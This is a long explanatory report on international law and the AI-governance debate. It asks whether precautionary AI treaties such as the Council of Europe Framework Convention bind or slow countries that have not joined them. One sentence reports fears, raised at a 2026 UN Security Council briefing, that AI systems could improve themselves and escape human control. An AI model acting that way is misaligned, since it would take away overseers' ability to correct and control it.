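# Do precautionary AI treaties constrain countries outside them?

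## What is the dispute about?

In international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), governments accept common rules or aims for how people build, sell and use the technology. Most agreements so far are statements of aims. The first binding treaty came from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. Officials, researchers and company executives have proposed other agreements, some of which would limit how capable AI systems may become. Much of this work is precautionary, meaning that its drafters put preventing serious but uncertain harm ahead of the benefits of moving faster.

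Governments are free to stay out of AI treaties. Some governments and companies argue that precautionary agreements still slow AI down in countries that did not join them or had no part in drafting them. Others, including the Secretary-General of the United Nations, argue that common rules spare those countries from conflicting ones and make people more willing to use AI.

When people on either side say "global rules", they may mean a treaty, a summit declaration or a European law. These work in very different ways, so this report defines its terms first.

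### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The basic terms come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title.

Negotiators adopt a text, and representatives of interested states then sign it. For most large treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the terms. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the treaty-making process, and it creates one duty in the meantime, which is not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A signatory can end that duty by making clear that it will not become a party.

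Ratification is the act by which a state tells the others that it consents to the terms. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty calls for. A state that never signed can often accede later, with the same legal effect. (Some routine treaties between two countries skip all this and bind on signature.)

An outsider is any state that is not a party to the treaty, whether or not it has signed. Even a state that has ratified may not yet be a party, because the treaty must also enter into force, and its own text usually sets the condition for that. Suppose a treaty requires five ratifications, and four states have ratified it while ten more have only signed. The treaty has no parties yet. If one of the ten then ratifies, the treaty has five parties, and the other nine signatories remain outsiders.

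Governments often call a document a declaration to show that they are stating aspirations and do not intend to create legal duties. The United Nations guide gives the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development as an example. But some declarations are treaties, including the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong between the United Kingdom and China. In AI, *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs, reports that more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which followed a summit in India in February 2026 and made wider access to computing power an objective.

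Some domestic laws also act across borders. The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that put AI systems on the EU market, and no foreign government had to consent to it. Export controls similarly affect other countries by restricting the sale of a technology to foreign buyers. Both kinds of law can affect a country without any treaty, so evidence about them is only indirect evidence about treaties.

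### Precaution, weak and strong

The Rio Declaration also contains the best-known statement of the precautionary principle. Its Principle 15, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes in full, provides that when the environment faces grave or permanent harm, governments may not use the absence of "full scientific certainty" as an excuse to put off cost-effective action. This is a weak form of the principle. It removes one excuse for inaction, but only when the threat is grave and the measures are worth their cost, and states apply it "according to their capabilities". A government following it could require AI companies to test whether their models help people build weapons, even without proof that they do, but it would still have to consider the cost of testing.

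The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk. They must show that the activity is safe, and regulators may step in without showing that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejected this form because it "leads in no direction at all". He argued that every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against unproven risks forbids all of them. For instance, holding back an AI system that reads medical scans might also lead to deaths. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Noah Sachs (2011) defended the strong form as a workable way to assign the burden of proof, one that requires firms to research the health and environmental risks themselves.

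Both forms appear in proposals for AI. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, António Guterres asked for common methods of evaluating risk, which roughly fits the weak form (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He also asked companies to prove that any system a child can reach is safe before they deploy it, which is close to the strong form. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, by the engineering professor Philippe Fauchet (2026), describes a still stronger idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Developers would agree on limits to what their systems can do, and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Guterres proposed a pledge and Pachocki an agreement among developers, but a treaty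 could include either.

Critics answer that precaution about AI guards against things that may never happen. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of whether states have a duty to regulate AI, quotes the trade association Chamber of Progress as saying that a proposed California safety law would make developers write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The study also cites a 2019 essay by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. It takes up the hard underlying question of how far anyone can weigh costs against benefits when the possible harm is enormous and its probability is unknown.

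### Progress in what?

"AI progress" can mean at least four things. One is frontier capability, or what the most capable general-purpose models can do. Another is research, the discovery of new methods and results. A third is the growth of a country's own AI companies. A fourth is adoption: how many people, firms and public services use AI, and how well.

The same policy can affect these differently. A rule that makes developers test a model for three months delays its release but may also persuade a cautious hospital to buy it. A ban on selling advanced chips to a country could hurt its AI companies without affecting its citizens' use of foreign chatbots.

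They also matter to different countries. The United States and China host roughly 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to SAIIA, and the United States alone has about three-quarters of the high-performance computing used to train advanced AI. Africa has about 1% of data-centre capacity, mostly for running models rather than training them. A treaty that capped frontier capability would not restrict anything most African countries now do, but it might affect what they can buy. Use is spread much more widely than development. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House technology adviser said that more than three-quarters of the billion people on the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States.

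### The argument in four premises

Nobody seems to have set out the full case that precautionary AI treaties constrain outsiders step by step. It needs four premises:

1. The agreement reflects the caution of the countries that led it.
2. Its obligations reach the outside country.
3. Those obligations slow a named kind of AI progress there.
4. Nothing the country gains in return makes up for the loss.

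The first premise is about what the treaty's text requires, and cautious language in the preamble is not evidence that the obligations are cautious. Leaders may want caution and still end up with a treaty that requires very little of it, because the terms are too diluted or mostly serve other aims.

A compliance obligation is something a government or company must do to satisfy a rule, such as testing, documenting, reporting or refraining from an activity. If a state has not consented to a treaty, the obligation must arise some other way, perhaps through foreign customers, chip suppliers, technical standards or diplomatic pressure, and each of these routes needs its own evidence.

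Evidence that compliance costs money does not establish the third premise, because a company may pay for an extra audit and still launch on the same day. To show a slowdown, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the agreement, and say which of the four kinds of progress slowed.

The last premise requires comparing gains and losses, which may fall on different people. A country's start-ups might lose sales while its patients get safer software. Possible gains include access to foreign markets after passing one set of tests, greater public trust, protection from accidents that begin abroad, and time to catch up while the leading countries hold back. Without this premise, one can still argue that a treaty slows outsiders down, but not that it leaves them worse off.

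### The American objection

On 24 January 2024, three technology trade associations, Chamber of Progress, Developers Alliance and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), wrote to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken about the AI convention that negotiators at the Council of Europe were then finishing. They urged him not to endorse binding requirements for private companies, arguing that doing so would hand American regulatory authority to "an unelected European body" and put the country's political and economic leadership in AI at risk.

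The associations argued that a treaty would limit lawmakers' choices in the middle of a debate, since Congress had held dozens of hearings on AI and state legislatures were considering more than 170 bills. Leading AI companies had already promised the White House that they would submit new systems to outside testing and label AI-generated content, and the associations feared "potentially conflicting and obligatory commitments" on top of those promises. They also expected unfair treatment, citing the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places special duties on very large online platforms. Of the six companies that the European Commission had listed under it, five were American and none was European.

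In their letter, the associations complain about lost control and clashing duties, which bears much more on the second premise than on the first. They do not use the word "precaution" or estimate how far the convention would slow any kind of progress. Their complaint is also not quite an outsider's, because they were warning about what would follow if the United States accepted the treaty, and a government can avoid that by not joining. The Digital Markets Act is closer to the outsider's problem, since it reached American firms without American consent, but it is a domestic law of the EU.

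According to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*, the associations wrote their letter in response to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that did not want the convention to exempt companies. In CAIDP's *Open Letter to CoE AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), dated the same day, civil-society organisations and researchers asked the EU to insist that the convention cover the public and private sectors equally.

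Two years later the objection had grown and become government policy. In September 2025, Kratsios told a UN debate that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He repeated the point at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026): "We totally reject global governance of AI."

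The New Delhi speech comes much closer than the letter to the full argument. Kratsios said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". He accused international forums, and the UN's Global Dialogue by name, of maintaining an atmosphere of fear. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he saw as a source of abundance that the world had abandoned for decades. The speech includes the caution of the first premise and the slowdown of the third, and the developing countries it describes as harmed are outsiders of a sort. But it lacks the second premise, because Kratsios named no treaty and did not explain how one would affect a country that had declined to join.

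Kratsios named several barriers to AI adoption, and treaties were not among them. In the United States, he said, the "two main limiting factors" are public trust and clear, predictable regulation. He called policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI". Developing countries, he said, are also short of finance and technical skill. So he accepts that rules can speed up adoption, but he objects to who makes them. He says governance "must be local", and he prefers rules for particular uses and sectors. He also announced an industry-led programme for common standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The speech was partly a sales pitch for a programme to export American AI.

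### Rules written elsewhere

Developing countries have a different complaint from the American one. They object to being "rule-takers", the usual term for states that join or follow rules written mainly by others. The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026) uses the term in describing a summit session on how developing economies could shape AI safety and standards "rather than remain rule-takers". According to CGTN's *Global South seeks seat at AI governance table* (2026), Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that poorer countries must stop being recipients of standards set without their voice.

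The most exact version comes from the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the UN that speaks jointly with China. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) of 13 May, the G77 said that cooperation between regulatory systems should not "impose standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". On 8 May it had asked for governance frameworks that "support, rather than constrain, development pathways", but in that statement it also called voluntary approaches insufficient and asked for adequate safeguards. It wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, roughly the opposite of what Kratsios wants. In Geneva in July, the G77 added that governance cannot succeed if only the most technologically capable countries shape it.

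The same rule can slow domestic companies in one country but not in another. If a rule requires an independent safety audit, it adds an expense in a country with many qualified auditors, but in a country with none it may amount to a ban on local products or a reason to buy foreign ones. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, therefore asks for "interoperability, not uniformity" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), meaning systems of rules that work together and still leave each country room to try its own.

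In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u point out that AI bills in Kenya and Ethiopia adopt the EU's method, which bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to risk. They don't think the European approach is bad in itself, but they worry that it assumes well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights, and that many African countries have not managed to enforce the data-protection laws they copied earlier. No treaty made Kenya or Ethiopia follow the EU. Yilma and Mutung'u suspect that the two countries want to "signal regulatory modernity", and if they are right, the pressure comes partly from inside.

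### The case for shared rules

Guterres spoke at the same New Delhi summit on the same day as Kratsios and said nearly the opposite. UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026) quotes him as saying that without a common baseline, regions would end up with incompatible policies and technical standards, which would "raise costs, weaken safety, and widen divides". This problem is usually called fragmentation, where countries set different rules for the same product and a seller has to meet each of them separately. IANS's *UN chief calls for global interoperability to mitigate AI fragmentation risks* (2026) reports his example of a start-up in New Delhi that could expand abroad if countries agreed on how to test systems and measure risk. Unlike a large American company, a small Indian one probably cannot afford a compliance team for every market.

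Critics of treaties tend to compare a world with common rules to one with few rules, whereas Guterres compares it to one in which dozens of governments each make their own. If he is right about the alternative, companies from non-member countries may face more obligations without a treaty than with one. Concern about fragmentation is widespread. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), which China hosts, calls for attention to fragmented governance, and the G77 warned against fragmentation in the same statement in which it objected to imposed standards.

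Guterres also argues that international oversight builds trust. In Geneva, he said people rely on aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers of those technologies to account. In New Delhi, according to a United Nations press release, he said common safety measures would extend that confidence across borders, to regulators and businesses as well as the public. Kratsios, by contrast, had used nuclear energy as his example of a technology lost to fear. Both agree that trust matters for adoption, but they disagree about whether international oversight produces it.

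The remaining argument does not depend on common rules saving money. AI systems built in one country can do harm in another, and no government can deal with that by regulating only its own companies. Fauchet argues that a company that adopts a stricter standard than its rivals falls behind them, so voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them", and he thinks the same is true of countries. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without accepting any oneself. On this view, outsiders' freedom from the rules is part of the problem the agreement has to overcome, because one country's unrestrained AI can undo the caution of all the others.

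Fauchet cites nuclear weapons as his precedent, since many states possess them and none has used them in war since 1945. He does not show that agreements are the reason. He grants that it is still unsettled what exactly the limits would be, who would check that developers keep to them, and how to write a standard when the technology changes so fast that the text would need revising within a year or two.

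## Can a treaty legally bind a country that has not joined it?

A treaty generally cannot bind a country that has not joined it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not create "obligations or rights for a third State without its consent", where a "third State" is a country that is not a party to the treaty.

The rule follows from how states make international law. No world legislature can pass statutes for everyone, so each state is largely its own lawmaker, as the trade-law scholar Joost Pauwelyn explains. If France and Japan agreed by treaty to cap the size of AI training runs, Brazil would not be bound, because it would have promised nothing. Lawyers hardly dispute the rule. According to *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the parallel rule for treaties involving international organisations, the drafters argued mainly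 about its consequences and exceptions.

A country that joins an AI treaty because it fears losing export markets is still legally bound by it. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty only when one state forced it on another by threatening or using armed force. During negotiations in the late 1960s, a group of mostly developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too, but they had to settle for a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

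### Accepting part of a treaty

A country can take on a single duty from a treaty without joining it. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties must intend the provision to create that duty, and the country must accept it expressly and in writing. Article 37 then requires both sides' consent to change or cancel the duty, unless they agreed otherwise.

A state outside a treaty can acquire rights under it more easily than obligations. If the parties mean to give a right to all states, outsiders are presumed to assent to it until they indicate otherwise, under Article 36 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. But a state that uses the right has to meet the conditions attached to it. Suppose an AI treaty opened a shared computing centre to every country, provided that users submitted their models for safety testing. An outsider would have to submit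 its models only if it used the centre.

### Signing without ratifying

A country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has a little less freedom than one that never signed, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges it not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty is much weaker than a duty to comply with the treaty. In a 2006 ruling on genetically modified crops, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel pointed out that Article 18 does not make a treaty's specific terms apply to a signatory.

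How Article 18 would apply to AI depends on the treaty. If the treaty required safety tests before release, a signatory whose companies released untested models before it took effect would probably not breach Article 18, because testing could still begin later. But if the treaty set a ceiling on capability, a signatory that exceeded it before the treaty took effect might well defeat the treaty's purpose.

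For a state that has already ratified, the duty lasts until the treaty enters into force, provided that this is not unduly delayed. Article 18 sets no deadline for a signatory that neither ratifies nor announces that it will stay out. The law professor Curtis Bradley noted in *U.S. Announces Intent Not to Ratify International Criminal Court Treaty* (2002) that a long silence might signal an intention to stay out, but the United States ratified the Genocide Convention 40 years after signing it in 1948.

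The best-known example of a state ending the duty is the American letter about the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the statute on 31 December 2000. Clinton said it had "significant flaws" but that signing would let the United States influence how the court developed, and he advised his successor not to send the treaty to the Senate until those flaws were dealt with. In the letter, dated 6 May 2002 and reproduced in the State Department's *International Criminal Court* (2002), President George W. Bush's Under Secretary of State John Bolton told the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and "[a]ccordingly" had no legal obligations arising from its signature. UN News' *US says it will not become party to Rome Statute* (2002) reports that the Secretary-General would follow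 normal practice and circulate the notice to the states concerned.

People often call this "unsigning", but the letter ended only the duty and left the signature in place. Bradley concluded that the letter was consistent with international law. He also questioned how much of a duty there had been to end, since the Vienna Convention does not define "object and purpose" and the United States has never ratified it. American officials accept much of the Convention as customary law, but it is unclear whether that includes Article 18. The United States has also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, and a similar letter would be enough to end whatever duty that signature created.

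### When a treaty rule becomes custom

Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule could bind countries outside the treaty by becoming part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as law. *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, requires both a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law. If 40 governments tested frontier models merely because it seemed prudent, their practice would not create a customary rule.

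The test is hard to pass. In 1969, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) rejected an argument by Denmark and the Netherlands that West Germany had to follow a rule for dividing up the North Sea bed, which came from a convention West Germany had signed but not ratified. The Court said such a rule could become custom within a short time only if state practice was extensive and virtually uniform, and included the states whose interests were specially affected. For a rule on frontier AI, those states would surely include the United States and China.

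Customary international law binds all states except persistent objectors, which are states that object while a rule is still forming, make their objection clear to other states, and maintain it. A state that first objects after the rule has settled is too late. The United States has been objecting to international AI rules in general. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, it rejected international AI controls while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). It is doubtful that such a general objection would count against a specific rule that nobody has written yet. But American refusal would make it difficult to show that a general practice exists at all. Small countries are more exposed to being bound, because a state that stays silent when it could have reacted to an emerging rule may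 appear to have accepted it.

Precaution may already be customary international law, in which case countries would owe it even without joining an AI treaty. The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, argued before the 2006 panel that the precautionary principle had become a general principle of international law. The United States replied that precaution had no agreed content, so states could hardly follow it out of a sense of legal duty. The panel declined to decide. It found that no international court had yet recognised the principle as general or customary law, that scholars were split, and that most of the treaties and declarations applying it were environmental. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution customary law, but that case was about seabed mining.

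A more recent opinion, on climate change, better supports the view that outsiders have duties. In July 2025, the ICJ advised that states have the same customary obligations whether or not they are parties to the climate treaties, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional-law blog, notes that this contradicts views the United States and Saudi Arabia had expressed. *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes the duty as one of "due diligence", meaning reasonable care to prevent harm, and says it includes regulating private companies. The Court added that a non-party that does not cooperate with the treaty regime bears the full burden of showing that its policies meet its customary duties. So the treaties do not bind outsiders, but they come close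 to being the standard by which outsiders are judged.

By the same argument, states might have a customary duty to take care that AI systems built on their territory do not cause serious harm abroad, and a widely ratified treaty would be evidence of what that care involves. But the climate opinion is advisory, so it binds no state directly, and it draws on decades of environmental practice that have no equivalent in AI. It would also be hard to derive specific rules, such as a three-month test or a limit on computing power, from a general duty of care.

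### Orders from the Security Council

The Security Council can impose duties on states without a new treaty. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and nearly every state is a member. States consented to this when they joined the UN, and they cannot take back that consent for individual decisions they dislike. Under Article 103, their Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties.

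Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in April 2004, is the nearest model for an AI rule. It requires all states not to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to pass and enforce laws against those groups' attempts to obtain them, and to control related materials and exports. These duties apply to India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The resolution did not make those countries parties to the treaty or require them to give up their own weapons. India, which was not on the Council at the time, was uneasy about 15 governments making law for all the others.

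To do the same for AI, the Council would have to determine that some use or development of AI threatened international peace, and then word its text as a decision rather than a recommendation. Nine of the 15 members would have to vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto the decision.

Executives from three AI companies briefed the Council on 23 September 2026, amid fears that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). At that meeting, the United Kingdom backed global standards and the United States opposed new international governance structures (Pandey, *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*, 2026). In November, Guterres told the Council that states should work towards a multilateral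 framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. He also wanted urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). If governments write either the framework or the weapons instrument as a treaty, it will bind only the states that consent to it.

Given its current position, the United States would probably veto a broad Security Council rule on AI. A narrower rule might pass, such as one against terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, though Resolution 1540 arguably covers much of that already. Because the United States and China have vetoes, the Council could bind countries such as Brazil or Nigeria against their will, but not the two countries where most frontier AI is built.

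### The biotech ruling

A treaty could also affect outsiders indirectly, if judges used it to interpret another agreement that the outsiders had joined. The European Communities tried this in EC–Biotech, a case decided in 2006. The trade lawyer Sungjoon Cho describes the dispute in ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that Europe had stopped approving genetically modified products in 1998, and that some European countries had banned products already approved. Europe defended itself by citing the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty that lets a party restrict imports of modified organisms when the science is uncertain.

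The argument depended on a phrase in Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account other rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel read "the parties" as all the parties to the treaty being interpreted, which here meant every WTO member. Argentina and Canada had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, and the United States had not signed it, so the panel concluded that it did not have to take the Protocol into account. It saw no reason why a sovereign state would agree to let treaties it had rejected affect the interpretation of one it had accepted.

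Critics thought this reading far too strict. The WTO has so many members that hardly any other treaty binds them all, and each new member makes complete overlap less likely. *WTO and MEAs* (2007), a commentary on a trade-law blog, warned that the reading, if confirmed, would make most environmental treaties useless in WTO disputes, and called the lack of an appeal regrettable. According to *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), a study by the International Law Commission also openly disagreed with the panel, rejecting the requirement that all WTO members agree to an outside treaty before it could count. The Commission's formal conclusions were more ambiguous.

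But the critics' approach would not have bound outsiders either. It considers whether the countries in the dispute have joined the outside treaty, and none of the three complainants was a party to the Protocol. Under that approach, the Convention on Biological Diversity, which Europe also cited, might have counted in two of the three complaints, because Argentina and Canada had ratified it and only the United States had not. The panel expressly left open what should happen when every country in a dispute has accepted a treaty but some other WTO members have not.

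The ruling also allowed judges to consult a treaty that does not bind everyone, much as they would a dictionary, to find a word's ordinary meaning. In an earlier case about shrimp, the WTO's Appellate Body used such treaties to decide that "exhaustible natural resources" included living things. An AI treaty's definition of "risk assessment" could similarly influence how judges read a trade agreement, but they would be free to ignore it.

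The ruling mostly protects countries outside an AI treaty. If a party to the treaty barred untested foreign systems and an outside country complained at the WTO, the party could not count on the treaty as a defence. It would have to justify the ban under the WTO agreements.

### From ratification to domestic law

Even when a country joins a treaty, the treaty's rules are not always enforceable in its courts. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present consent, and the Senate often attaches conditions. Presidents also make many international agreements without that vote, either under powers they already have or with the approval of both houses of Congress. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 without seeking the Senate's consent.

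The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but American courts directly apply only those that are self-executing. The rest need implementing legislation, an act of Congress that turns the country's promise into rules for people and companies. When the Senate consented to the Genocide Convention in 1986, it told the president not to complete ratification until Congress had passed such a law, which Congress did in 1988.

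*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows what can happen without legislation. The ICJ had ruled that the United States broke a consular treaty by failing to tell Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate, and that the United States had to review their cases. President Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the ICJ's judgment was not enforceable in American courts without an act of Congress, and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August. The United States was still in breach of its international obligations, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from using its own law as an excuse.

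A treaty clause requiring governments to make AI developers assess risks would almost certainly need legislation of this kind. The American trade associations that feared handing authority to "an unelected European body" were therefore only partly right. Congress would still write American companies' duties, but ratification would oblige the United States under international law to impose such duties.

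### Duties for states, effects on companies

Law alone gives very little support to the claim that AI treaties bind countries outside them. A treaty binds only its parties unless an outsider accepts its terms. A country that signs without ratifying takes on one narrow duty, which it can end by sending a letter. The Security Council cannot act if a permanent member vetoes the action. Customary international law is the best legal argument for the claim, but so far it imposes at most a general duty to take care, and nobody has shown that this duty slows any kind of AI progress.

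International law does, however, let parties apply their rules to foreigners on their own territory. This was one of the American worries about the Rome Statute, which lets the court try citizens of a non-party country for crimes committed in a party's territory. Bolton's letter ended the duties that the United States took on by signing, but it could not end the court's jurisdiction over Americans in those cases. Similarly, a country that joined an AI treaty could require safety tests of every company selling in its market, including those from countries that had refused to join. Those countries' governments would have no obligations under the treaty, but their companies would have to run the tests or stop selling there.

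## What does the first binding AI treaty require, and of whom?

The first binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, leaves each member country almost entirely free to decide whether to require safety tests of every company selling in its market. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its parties undertake to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. It does not limit how capable a system may be or how much computing power a developer may use to train it.

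A framework convention sets general duties that later agreements can make more specific. The Council of Europe (2024) published an explanatory report with this one. In it, the drafters explain their wording and repeatedly say that they wanted to give governments flexibility, though the report is not an authoritative interpretation.

### One ratification out of five

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. According to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), 20 states and the European Union had signed by late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In early December, the short list of recent events on the Council of Europe treaty office's home page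 included no further ratification.

The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member state of the Council of Europe. Its 27 members do belong to the Council of Europe, but they cannot supply the three for now, because their governments agreed in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that only the Union should become a party. That leaves the Council of Europe's other 19 members, of which 15 have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. If three of them and one more signatory ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

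The Council of Europe's website lists the EU under "Parties", but the convention has not entered into force, so no country is a party to it yet.

Only Council of Europe members, the EU and 11 other states that helped to draft the convention can sign it now. Seven of the 11 are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others are Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Brazil, China, India and every African country can join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and any existing party can block an invitation. The G77's complaint that a few capable countries shape the rules fits this treaty quite well.

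### What a party has to do

The duties fall on governments rather than directly on companies, and many of them require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures. The drafters chose "maintain" so that a government could rely on laws it already has. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that non-binding guidance can also count as a measure, and that the convention applies to AI the human rights a party already recognises, without creating new ones.

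The convention has seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Under the equality principle, for example, a party must have measures to ensure that the use of AI respects its existing laws against discrimination. A country that already outlaws discriminatory hiring, whatever tools the employer uses, may have little to add. The principles of reliability and safe innovation require even less. A party has to promote reliable AI only "as appropriate", and is only called on to allow controlled environments, often called regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under a regulator's supervision.

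The articles on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to decide who receives a benefit, and rejects an applicant. If the system can significantly affect human rights, the government must make sure the office documents how the system works and how staff use it. The applicant must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and must have an authority to complain to. Where the context calls for it, governments should also make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot on a government website.

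Each party to the treaty judges for itself whether a system's effect on human rights is "significant". It also decides whether AI has "substantially informed" a decision, such as one where an official signs off on whatever the software recommends. Existing human-rights law limits how narrowly a government can read these terms, but two parties could still treat the same software differently and both comply.

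Article 16, on risk management, is the most precautionary part of the treaty. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to keep doing so while a system is in use. The measures must include documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, tests before a system's first use and after any significant change to it.

These requirements all depend on how severe and probable the harm is, so they are close to the weak form of the precautionary principle. Developers do not have to prove that a system is safe before they release it. A government may limit detailed assessments to certain categories of system and ask less of companies with fewer resources. This partly addresses the worry about countries with few qualified auditors, since they could start with a short list of risky uses.

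The convention does not ban any use of AI. Each party must "assess the need" for a moratorium, a ban or some other measure on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could meet this requirement by studying live facial recognition in public places, judging it compatible with those values and leaving it legal. The drafters advise governments to consider a ban only when a use poses an unacceptable risk, and to review any ban so that they can lift it later.

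### Research, security and defence

The convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trains a frontier model and tests it only internally would therefore normally fall outside the convention. Once the company releases the model, the exemption ends and the system, including its design, must in principle comply.

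*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews, reports that civil-society groups asked for clear duties from the earliest stages of research, and some called for mandatory impact assessments at the design stage. Government officials resisted because they feared stifling innovation. As a result, the convention has little to do with research and frontier capability, two of the four kinds of AI progress. If it slows anything, it will more likely be adoption or the growth of domestic companies.

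Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence, which is outside the Council of Europe's remit.

The United States wanted a stricter treaty on national security than EU governments did. According to Hoxtell, American officials argued for covering security uses of AI, partly because governments such as China's could then join only by accepting limits on those uses. EU governments had just insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act. They gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, no mandate to negotiate about it, and the Americans eventually gave way.

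### Two ways to deal with companies

The convention treats AI in government differently from AI in business. Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a city's benefits software. Every other company comes under Article 3(1)(b), which requires each party to "address risks and impacts" from private AI. The party can do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

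Those other measures can be quite light. The Council of Europe's explanatory report states that the duty "does not necessarily require additional legislation" and that voluntary measures may be enough. A government has to do something, but it could perhaps point to its existing consumer law and a code of conduct that companies had agreed to follow.

When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take other measures. It can change its declaration at any time. Norway has declared that it will apply them, and Ukraine that it will take other measures. The EU will use the AI Act to apply them to companies that sell or use AI in the EU. Overheid.nl lists no declaration from the United States, Canada, Japan or the United Kingdom, but these countries can wait until they ratify to make one.

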